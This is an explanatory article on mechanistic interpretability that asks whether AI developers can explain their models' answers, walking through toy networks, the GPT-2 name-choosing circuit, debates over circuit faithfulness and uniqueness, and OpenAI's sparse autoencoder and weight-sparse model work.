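# Can AI developers explain how their models arrive at answers?

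## What developers know about a model and what they do not

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, calculating at every step which piece is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are all built on such models. The three companies choose the design and training method of their models, and they can reproduce a model's calculations. But for most answers, they cannot explain what procedure those calculations follow, the way the maker of tax software can explain how its program works out a bill. Mechanistic interpretability, the field of research into these procedures, began in the 2010s with networks that recognise images and turned to language models around 2021.

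### From a question to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Peru?" The program first cuts the question into perhaps seven tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It then replaces each token with a long list of numbers from a table. After that, the model works only with these lists, one for each position in the text.

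The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two jobs. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. For every position, the model calculates three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. If "Peru" has a share of 0.8 at the final question mark, most of what attention adds there comes from "Peru".

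The layer also contains neurons, which process each position separately. A neuron multiplies every number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a term researchers also use for the other numbers a model computes along the way. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, and they stay fixed while the model answers, whereas activations differ from one question to the next.

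After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 5 for "Lima", 2 for "Cusco" and 1 for "The", the conversion would raise the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide each result by their total. "Lima" would get 93.6%, "Cusco" 4.7% and "The" 1.7%. The program then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. In CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, gave the example that the model predicts "jelly" after "peanut butter and". That is accurate but does not explain how the model arrives at the probabilities.

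### Four kinds of knowledge

Developers know a model's architecture because they choose the number of layers, the length of the lists of numbers it uses, and the arrangement of attention and neurons. They also know the training process. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes its main stage. The parameters start out as random numbers, the model predicts the next word of a text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times, and developers don't choose the resulting values. In a footnote to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly writes that developers set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but that the mechanisms emerge from these ingredients and "our understanding of them is poor".

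Developers can also know all the arithmetic behind a single answer. Anyone who holds the weights can record every activation, which Quanta Magazine likens to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on each neuron. They can repeat the calculation too, because the same weights, text and random draws give the same answer if the computer adds its numbers in the same order. The order matters because of rounding. On most computers, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives a different last digit depending on which pair is added first. Busy servers often change the order, but engineers can keep it the same when they need an exact repeat.

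What is mostly missing is the procedure in terms that a person can follow. A network small enough to write out in full shows why a record of the arithmetic does not supply it. The network has two inputs, x and y, each of them 0 or 1, and two neurons:

- first neuron = the larger of 0 and x + y
- second neuron = the larger of 0 and x + y − 1
- output = first neuron − 2 × second neuron

When both inputs are 1, the network's activations are 2 and 1 and its output is 0. This record is complete, but it fits many possible procedures. The network might always output 0, or it might output 0 whenever x is 1. The other cases narrow down the possibilities. The output is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when one input is 1 and the other is 0, so the network detects whether its inputs differ. Finding this out required testing all four combinations of 0 and 1. Nobody can test every possible input to a language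 model, because the inputs include any text that someone might type. Even for this network, the description holds only for the inputs tested, since the network also outputs 0 for 2 and 0, which differ.

The same toy network shows how an explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong. Suppose someone claims that the network subtracts one input from the other and drops any minus sign. This gives the right output in all four cases, but the network actually adds the inputs. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed. The subtraction explanation is only plausible, and comparing outputs in those four cases would not reveal the error.

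Changing an internal activation and observing the effect on the output, which is called an intervention, would distinguish the faithful account from the subtraction account. On the faithful account, the first neuron counts the ones, and the second becomes active only when there are two of them and cancels the count. This predicts that if a researcher holds the second neuron at zero while both inputs are 1, the output will rise from 0 to 2, and it does. The subtraction account gives no reason to expect this result.

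Interventions on real language models work on the same principle but give messier results. Researchers have located where a model stores certain facts by recording activations from one prompt and inserting them while the model processes another. But Quanta Magazine reports that, even with strong evidence that a concept is stored in one part of a model, researchers can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of it by editing a different part. They have also found separate clusters of components doing identical work, and have switched off one component and seen others take over its function. A researcher who disables a part and sees no change cannot conclude that the part was doing nothing, and an explanation that passes one such test may still leave out much of what matters.

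### Features, circuits and shared neurons

To describe a procedure, researchers need units larger than single numbers. The basic unit is the feature, a pattern of activations that stands for something a person can name, such as "Texas". OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) more cautiously describes patterns "that we hope are human interpretable". The caution is fair, because researchers guess the name after looking at the texts in which the pattern appears. Researchers can also manipulate features. When Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

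A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out a task. Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI set out the idea for image-recognition networks in *Zoom In* (2020). Amodei gives an example from that period, in which a car-detecting neuron takes input from wheel-detecting neurons and combines a wheel low in the picture with other visual signals. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a circuit in a language model. In Python code, text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind. OpenAI found a handful of connections that detect which kind came first and use an attention step to copy that information to the end of the text. This circuit still did the task after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. However, they had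 trained this model to be readable by forcing most of its weights to zero. It is much smaller than a commercial model, and OpenAI still has not interpreted large parts of it.

Individual neurons in ordinary models are often hard to interpret. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers began studying language models, they could interpret some neurons immediately, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of different words and concepts. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons.

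An example with three features and two neurons shows how that could work. Suppose the features are "France", "cooking" and "past tense", and activations can be negative or positive. France is represented by activations of 1 and 0 on the two neurons, cooking by −0.5 and 0.87, and past tense by −0.5 and −0.87. We can read a feature back by multiplying each neuron's current activation by the feature's number for that neuron, adding the two products, and counting a negative total as zero.

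| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | France, read back | Cooking, read back | Past tense, read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Past tense | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| France and cooking | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, it comes through perfectly. When two are active, each comes through at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. That is a reasonable assumption for language, since OpenAI notes that only a small fraction of concepts matter in any given context. Someone who studied only neuron 1 would see it respond to France, cooking and the past tense, and would find nothing that connects them.

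Anthropic's researchers found such arrangements in very small networks they had trained. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post explaining that work, describes one in which two neurons do the work of five. Researchers disagree about how much superposition accounts for the neurons of full-sized models.

### What the developers say

OpenAI has acknowledged in three posts that there are limits to what it knows about its models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), it called the understanding of how models work internally "still very limited". A year later it wrote that engineers can design, assess and repair cars from the specifications of their components, but that neural networks cannot be broken down into identifiable components, so nobody can reason about their safety in the same way. In November 2025 it wrote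 that it designs the rules of training, "but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

Google's account is similar. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told CBS News in 2023 that people in the field call part of AI a black box: "you can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got wrong." He added that they had some ideas and that their understanding was improving. In December 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's announcement of a set of interpretability tools, still described the internal decision-making of language models as "largely opaque".

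Amodei makes the strongest admission of ignorance, writing that when a model summarises a financial document, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level", why it chooses certain words over others. His wording allows for some less precise knowledge. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at 3% or less. Anthropic's stated goal for 2027 is for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably, which is less demanding than explaining any given answer.

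He also has reasons to emphasize this. In his essay, he argues for more interpretability research and for export controls on chips, and he says that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from being able to explain decisions. Those interests would be a reason to discount the admission if only he made it, but his competitors make it too, and so do academics with no model to sell. One of them, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, speaking to Quanta Magazine, compared developers to a gardener who has watered and weeded a tomato plant and has no idea how it works.

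Amodei's further claim, that this ignorance is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, is less convincing. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on the AI policy blog Hyperdimensional, points out that steam engines ran for a long time before anyone understood the physics behind them. The comparison is good up to a point, but the builders of those engines could say what each valve was for even without a theory of heat, and nobody can yet do that for most parts of a large language model.

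In 2026, researchers at AI companies were still describing limits on what they can learn about their models. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's safety methods, wrote in September that auditing models for hidden problems "is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him alongside a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI's growing abilities. Altman's remark concerns AI's effects on the world, not whether OpenAI can explain a model's answers. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, comes closer to that question. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he worries that even when researchers understand some of what a neuron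 does, they will struggle to guarantee that their picture is complete.

### Black boxes, secrets and access

Some researchers object to the phrase "black box". Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post by a self-described armchair researcher, argues that the phrase confuses the claim that nobody can look inside a model with the claim that nobody fully understands what is there. The first claim is false for anyone who has the weights, since they can read the model's internal state layer by layer. Henry compares this to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does. The objection to the phrase is correct but changes little, because Henry agrees that no one fully understands these models, which was Pichai's point.

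Paying customers, on the other hand, see only the text they send and the text they receive. Companies that sell access to closed models generally publish neither the weights nor a full account of the training data, so developers may understand some of what puzzles outsiders. A case from 2023 shows how hard it can be to tell whether they do. CBS News reported that a Google model had adapted to Bengali, a language it "was not trained to know", and Manyika said that after very little prompting it could translate all of Bengali. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell replied that the model had most likely been trained on Bengali. According to AIwire (2023), she accused Google of choosing to remain ignorant of the full scope of its training data, and suspected that it had an incentive not to understand the model. If she was right, Google could have found the explanation by searching its data, and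 the mystery came from neither secrecy nor a limit of science.

A model is hard to explain even for people who have its weights. Google has released the weights of its Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, and outsiders who download them face the same unexplained numbers as Google's staff. However, they can record activations and carry out interventions, which lets them test what Google DeepMind or anyone else reports about those models. The weights of Claude and Gemini are not public, so outsiders can try a published method on another model but have to rely on the company for what it found in its own.

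## How GPT-2 small picks a name

In 2022, a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published what it believed was the most detailed account yet of how a language model does a task from start to finish. The team studied how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes one sentence pattern. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this choice to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are spread evenly across 12 layers. A head is an attention unit that works in parallel with the others in its layer, using its own queries, keys and values.

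The team picked the task partly because a simple rule solves it: list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one left. The model could have been following a different rule that gives the same answers, so the team needed to examine its internal computations.

"Interpretability in the Wild" measured the model's preference with the logit difference. A logit is the score a token gets before the model converts scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score for the right name ("Mary") minus the score for the wrong one ("John"). GPT-2 small's average difference over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and it preferred the right name in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name e^3.56, or about 35, times as likely as the wrong one. The logit difference doesn't show how likely the model is to produce a name at all. The right name had an average probability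 of only 49%, because other words can also follow "to".

### Swapping activations between sentences

The team mainly used activation patching, which inserts activations saved from one sentence while the model processes another. The rest of the calculation continues as usual, and the change in the output shows what the inserted activations contribute.

For example, the team found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a strong effect on the answer. To learn what information they carried, the team ran the model on sentences that differed from the original in a controlled way, then inserted the heads' activations from those runs into the run on the original. The table gives the average result for each condition, with an example sentence.

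| Source of the four heads' activations | Repeated name | Where it first stands | Logit difference, Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went…, John gave… | Same | Same | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Peter went…, Peter gave… | Unrelated | Same | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary went…, John gave… | Same | Swapped | −0.99 |
| When Mary and John went…, Mary gave… | Swapped | Swapped | −3.16 |

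In the third row, John is still the repeated name, but he first appears as the second word of the sentence instead of the fourth. That change alone lowered the logit difference by 4.54, so that "Mary" went from being about 35 times as likely as "John" to "John" being 2.7 times as likely as "Mary". Using unrelated names in the right positions lowered it much less. The team summed up its results as roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each term is 1 for the original information, −1 for swapped and 0 for unrelated. So these heads mostly pass on where the repeated name first stood, and to a lesser extent which name it was, which the simple rule about crossing out names does not predict.

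### The circuit

To find the relevant heads in the first place, the team used a narrower version of the method, called path patching. It changes only what one head sends directly to chosen later parts, and holds the other heads at their original values. The team began with the heads that directly changed the final scores, then looked for heads that influenced those, and so on back towards the input. Running forwards, the circuit works as follows. (Head 3.0 is head 0 of layer 3, and both counts start at zero.)

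1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend to the first "John" and record its position. Four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) get the same information by a detour. Two previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) have already marked "went" as the word that follows "John", and the induction heads use this mark to attend from the second "John" to "went".
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, with S for "subject") collect this information from the second "John". They change the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to the first "John".
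3. Also at "to", three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend mainly to "Mary" and raise the score of the name they attend to.

The evidence for the copying step is good. When the team simulated a name mover attending entirely to one name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, instead lower the score of "Mary". The team speculated that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Later researchers called 10.7 a "copy-suppression head", and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses that label in its experiments on the circuit.

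The last eight heads are the backups. To check that it had not missed any name movers, the team switched off the three it had found, all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had previously contributed little took over the copying. Only four of the eight resemble name movers in normal operation, and one of the others usually copies "John". The team guessed that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't come to depend on any one of them, but the team did not test this.

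### Three tests and their results

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the 26 heads fully account for the model's choice of name. To switch off a head, they replaced its activation with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps the information that a name should come next.

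Call the whole model M and the circuit C. F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside C is off, and C \ K is the circuit without some set of heads K. The three tests are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so the circuit and the model respond alike to damage.
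- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there is a set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large, so every head matters in some situation.

The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, which means that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. A cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1. The cruder circuit is the worse explanation but scores better on faithfulness, which is why the team wanted a completeness test. An explanation can be perfectly faithful even if it includes only one of a model's two separate routes to an answer. The omission shows up only when someone disables that route and the model still answers correctly.

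The 26-head circuit did well on completeness when the team removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the team also searched for the largest gap by adding heads to K one at a time. The search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full logit difference, so the circuit fails the completeness test. One set consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and the researchers could not say why that combination mattered. It is not known what the circuit is missing.

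All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some passed narrowly. Switching off head 0.1 when the other two duplicate-token heads are already off reduces the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. For two of the backup heads, the largest reported effect is 0.04, about 1% of the model's total.

The tests also left the neurons on throughout. When the team switched off the neurons in every layer except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model needs them for this task. The explanation does not cover what they do.

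Even so, the team could use the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When the team put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the pattern, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the figure was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The team concedes that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

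### Why the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* and found that the 87% depends heavily on how it is measured. When they switched off individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues inserted activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, and some variants gave scores below 0%.

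The circuit's score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 3 ÷ 3.5, or 86%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 67% and 200%, which average 133%. Real sentences vary at least this much, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, which is a problem for anyone trying to explain a particular answer.

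Miller and colleagues argue that the task a circuit must perform depends partly on how researchers switch parts of the model off. Setting activations to zero also deletes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes that test must include the parts that work out that a name is needed. Replacing activations with averages supplies that information, so the circuit doesn't need those parts. They checked the argument on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are known. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on these models, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuits using the same method of switching parts off as the search.

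None of this refutes what Wang and colleagues found about particular heads, and the name movers still copy names. But it does mean that "87% faithful" is meaningless without a description of the test, and that a score from one method is no evidence that the circuit would pass another.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A more basic worry is that a different circuit might pass the same tests. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can single out one set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, detects whether two inputs differ, as the toy network in the previous section does.

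In that one network, the researchers found 85 circuits that could each do the task perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates. Interventions did not single out one explanation either. The researchers took two different formulas for the function and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps when changed. Both formulas fitted perfectly, with 159 such matches in total. An intervention can rule out a wrong explanation, as it did for the toy network, but more than one explanation can remain.

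These results rest on strong assumptions. The networks have no attention, and the researchers counted any circuit with the right outputs as an explanation, without a completeness test like Wang's. When they trained one network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks with the same weights, so they may allow fewer explanations too. The researchers accept that the problem might not affect large models, but argue that anyone who believes it doesn't has to show why.

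A year later, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2 on the name task itself. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, they trained a search to find one circuit and then another that shared as few connections with it as possible. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with 96 in common. Each chose the right name every time when the researchers set the rest of the model's connections to zero.

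It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When the researchers deleted the first circuit and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, although most of the second circuit was still in place. Perhaps the 96 shared connections were essential, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the search has silenced the connections around it. In the second case, the search would have partly built a mechanism instead of finding one. Chen and colleagues believe the alternatives are part of the model's normal operation. They say their findings do not invalidate circuit research, but that a circuit is one valid account among many.

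Others reply that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, some using rare words and others common words. The circuits had different connections, but a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. The researchers could also swap internal activations between rare and common words without changing the result. Jingcheng Niu is also an author of *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its differing circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

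Another possible reply is to add a rule for choosing between explanations. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose taking the most concise explanation that reproduces both what each part does and the final output. Méloux and colleagues doubt that brevity is enough, because in their experiments it could not single out one explanation. They also mention a pragmatic view, on which having several explanations is harmless if each lets people predict and control the model. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics, but those make identical predictions in every case, whereas two explanations of a model may agree on every sentence tested and disagree on the next one. The pragmatic view is therefore reasonable for sentences like the tested ones, but much weaker for a safety check that has to cover new situations.

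### What the formal results cover

Researchers can see which words an attention head attends to, but they have no such view of neurons, which Wang and colleagues left out. So they often study neurons through a replacement network, a second network trained to imitate part of the model using features that people can name. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined how well these networks still imitate the model when the wording of a sentence changes.

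They first searched for synonyms that would disturb the features. In one replacement network for GPT-2, swapping a single word for a synonym could leave only about 11 of the 20 most active features in place, averaged across layers. They then used formal verification, which proves a limit for every input in a set instead of testing examples. Their criterion is |h − R(h)| ≤ δ for every h in the set, where h is the model's list of activations at a layer, R(h) is the replacement network's version, and the limit applies to each number in the list. The set covers a region around the activations that synonyms produce. A smaller proven δ means a more faithful replacement. Errors grew in GPT-2's later layers. Their searches found actual inputs with large errors, so a weakness in the proof method can't be the whole explanation. Retraining one replacement network cut the proven limit by about 90%, but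 they could still guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay in place after a change of wording.

The paper's proofs cover one layer at a time, mostly in GPT-2, because the method cannot yet handle a whole model. They do not apply to circuits of attention heads or, despite the paper's title, prove that mechanistic interpretability is impossible. Some of the replacement network's features should have changed when the researchers replaced one word with a synonym, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases. An explanation with a low δ could still be incomplete, since a replacement network can lack a feature altogether. *Certified Circuits* (2026) pursues guarantees for circuits themselves and uses the name task as one of its test cases.

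### The work behind one sentence pattern

Wang and colleagues do not say how long the work took, but the paper has five authors, and they left out some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. Miller and colleagues write that circuits have generally taken "a large amount of researcher-effort" to uncover. Wang and colleagues studied 15 sentence templates, each with two names and one word to predict, in a model far smaller than today's. They had also chosen a task whose procedure they could guess in advance.

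Software can now find the connections that affect a model's answer, either by removing connections or by estimating their importance. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit, runs six of these automatic methods on the name task and compares the results with the heads that Wang's team found by hand. This checks whether a method finds the right parts, but most tasks have no hand-made answer to compare with, and someone still has to work out what each part does. AI systems might take over that work too, but the name task is a poor test of whether they can, because they may have memorized the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 reciting the published circuit from memory and wrongly crediting it to Anthropic.

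Explaining the answer to an ordinary question is harder in several ways. To explain why a model answers "Lima" when someone asks for the capital of Peru, a researcher has to choose another prompt for comparison. Replacing "Peru" with "Chile" would reveal the parts of the model that distinguish countries, but not those that detect a request for a capital, because both prompts contain one. The answer also depends on stored facts, and explaining those probably means explaining neurons. If the user asks for a 200-word answer, the model makes more than 200 predictions, and the circuit behind one may not explain the next. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace influences between features on a single prompt, do not need templates, and Google DeepMind has tried circuit analysis on a much larger model. Wang's team took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that some of the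 heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to the two names. The team did not work out what those heads were doing.

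## OpenAI's search for readable parts in its models

The account of how GPT-2 small picks a name describes attention heads and leaves out the neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. OpenAI has tried two ways to find parts that are easier to understand. In 2024 it trained a second network to translate GPT-4's activations into features. In 2025 it trained small language models with so few connections that people could trace some of them by hand.

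### How a sparse autoencoder works

The translating network is a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of activations at one point in a model and tries to rebuild that list from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper that OpenAI first released in June 2024, use these formulas:

- Encoder: z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))
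- Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b
- Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is a list of the model's activations, and b is a list of learned numbers that the encoder subtracts from x. W_enc contains a row of weights for each feature, which the encoder uses to calculate that feature's score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_dec contains a pattern of activations for each feature. The decoder multiplies each pattern by its feature's score and adds the results to b to get x̂, the rebuilt list. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂.

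The three features that shared two neurons in the earlier example can serve as a tiny dictionary. Suppose that k is 1, b is zero, the encoder uses the same numbers as the decoder, and the two neurons have activations of 0.8 and 0.6.

| Feature | Pattern | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cooking | −0.5, 0.87 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Past tense | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.92 | 0 |

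The decoder turns this into activations of 0.8 and 0, so the loss is 0.6², or 0.36. If we add a fourth feature with the pattern 0, 1 and raise k to 2, the autoencoder keeps France at 0.8 and the new feature at 0.6, so the loss falls to zero.

But we have no idea what the fourth feature stands for. It might represent plural nouns, or it might just reduce the remaining reconstruction error. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the features. Researchers hope that readable features will emerge anyway, because a few active features should be an efficient way to describe a text that involves only a few concepts. Gao and colleagues point out an extreme case where this fails. If k is 1 and the dictionary is unlimited, the autoencoder could have a separate entry for every possible list of activations. It would then rebuild every list perfectly,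 but we would learn nothing from its features.

Earlier sparse autoencoders were trained with a penalty on the total of the scores. The penalty kept most features inactive, but it also pushed the remaining scores below their proper values. Fixing k, the number of features that can be active at once, avoids this problem.

### Sixteen million features

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. The team found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in large dictionaries could stop activating altogether during training. Two changes to the training cut this to 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary, leaving about 15 million working features. One of these features responds to phrases about things being flawed, especially people.

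The team also checked the quality of features, mostly in dictionaries for GPT-2 small. It collected 61 sets of texts with yes-or-no labels, for properties such as sentiment, and looked for the single feature that best predicted each label. Larger dictionaries generally did better. This test takes little computing power, but it relies on researchers guessing correctly which features a model should have.

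OpenAI's team also tested whether a short description could predict when a feature is active. The company's earlier scoring method had given a high score to the description "stop" for a feature that was active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". That description covers every case where the feature is active, but also many where it isn't. Using GPT-4 to check for these false alarms cost too much, so the team used a cheaper program that writes descriptions as short word patterns with gaps.

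The researchers also removed features one at a time to see how widely the next-token scores changed. If features match the units the model calculates with, removing one should affect few scores. By their measure, removing a feature affected 10–14% of the scores, compared with 60% for removing a single number from GPT-2's own list of activations.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that most of the GPT-4 dictionary is readable. Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of randomly sampled activations did not fit a single meaning well enough, especially in GPT-4. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

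### What the reconstruction lost

To measure how much the autoencoder missed, the team ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's rebuilt activations in place of the real ones at that layer. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The 10% refers to training compute, not to the share of GPT-4 that the dictionary explains. Each further increase in compute improves predictions by less, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute still gets most of the easy words right. But the improvement from the last tenfold increase makes a new model worth building, and it probably includes many of the harder abilities that people would most like to have explained, though the figure doesn't show which abilities got worse.

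Gao and colleagues also report a more flattering figure, 98.2%, but warn against relying on it. It uses a comparison from earlier research, in which the worst case is the model's performance with all activations at that layer set to zero. Zeroing a whole layer harms performance so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose the model's normal prediction error is 2, and zeroing the layer raises it to 10. A reconstruction with an error of 2.14 recovers 7.86 of the 8 points, or 98%.

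A larger dictionary would miss less. OpenAI estimated that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model might take billions or even trillions of features, at least 60 times as many as it had. Even then, some error may remain, because the curve the team fitted to its GPT-4 results levels off at about 9% of the error from always guessing the average activations. Some of the remaining error may be noise, and some may be structure that a list of features cannot represent.

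In GPT-2 small, the written descriptions of features also left unexplained most of what the autoencoder did rebuild. The researchers tested the descriptions by replacing each feature's real score with the score its description predicted, then running the model. In the best case, the model did better than a program that predicts each word from the previous one alone, which is a very easy standard to beat. The descriptions could only capture simple word patterns, so better descriptions might explain more.

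### Why a dictionary is not a procedure

OpenAI says that its dictionary covers one place in GPT-4 and does not show how the model computes its features or what it does with them. Even with a perfect dictionary, this would limit what we could explain. If we asked GPT-4 for the capital of Peru, we might find active features for "Peru", "capital city" and "Lima" near the end of the model. The same features could be active whether the model had retrieved a stored fact or copied "Lima" from an earlier message. To tell which, we would need to know what made the "Lima" feature active and how later layers used it.

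Tracing those connections is hard even if the features are readable. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao distinguishes features that are rarely active from features that have few connections. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find the rarely active kind. A feature that is active in one text out of a million may still connect to thousands of others, and its effect on an answer may be the sum of many small influences. Researchers have also questioned whether dictionaries are necessary. Google DeepMind later reported negative results with sparse autoencoders, and Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons can describe its activity just as sparsely.

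### Training a model with few connections

OpenAI's second approach limits the connections directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each adjustment to the weights, the program kept only the largest ones and set the rest to zero. It kept fewer as training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

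The researchers then wrote 20 simple coding tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it. A node is a single number in the model's calculation, such as the activation of one neuron. The researchers gave every node an on/off switch and tried to turn off as many as possible while keeping the model accurate. Nodes that were off were held at their average activation. On average, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predict code equally well.

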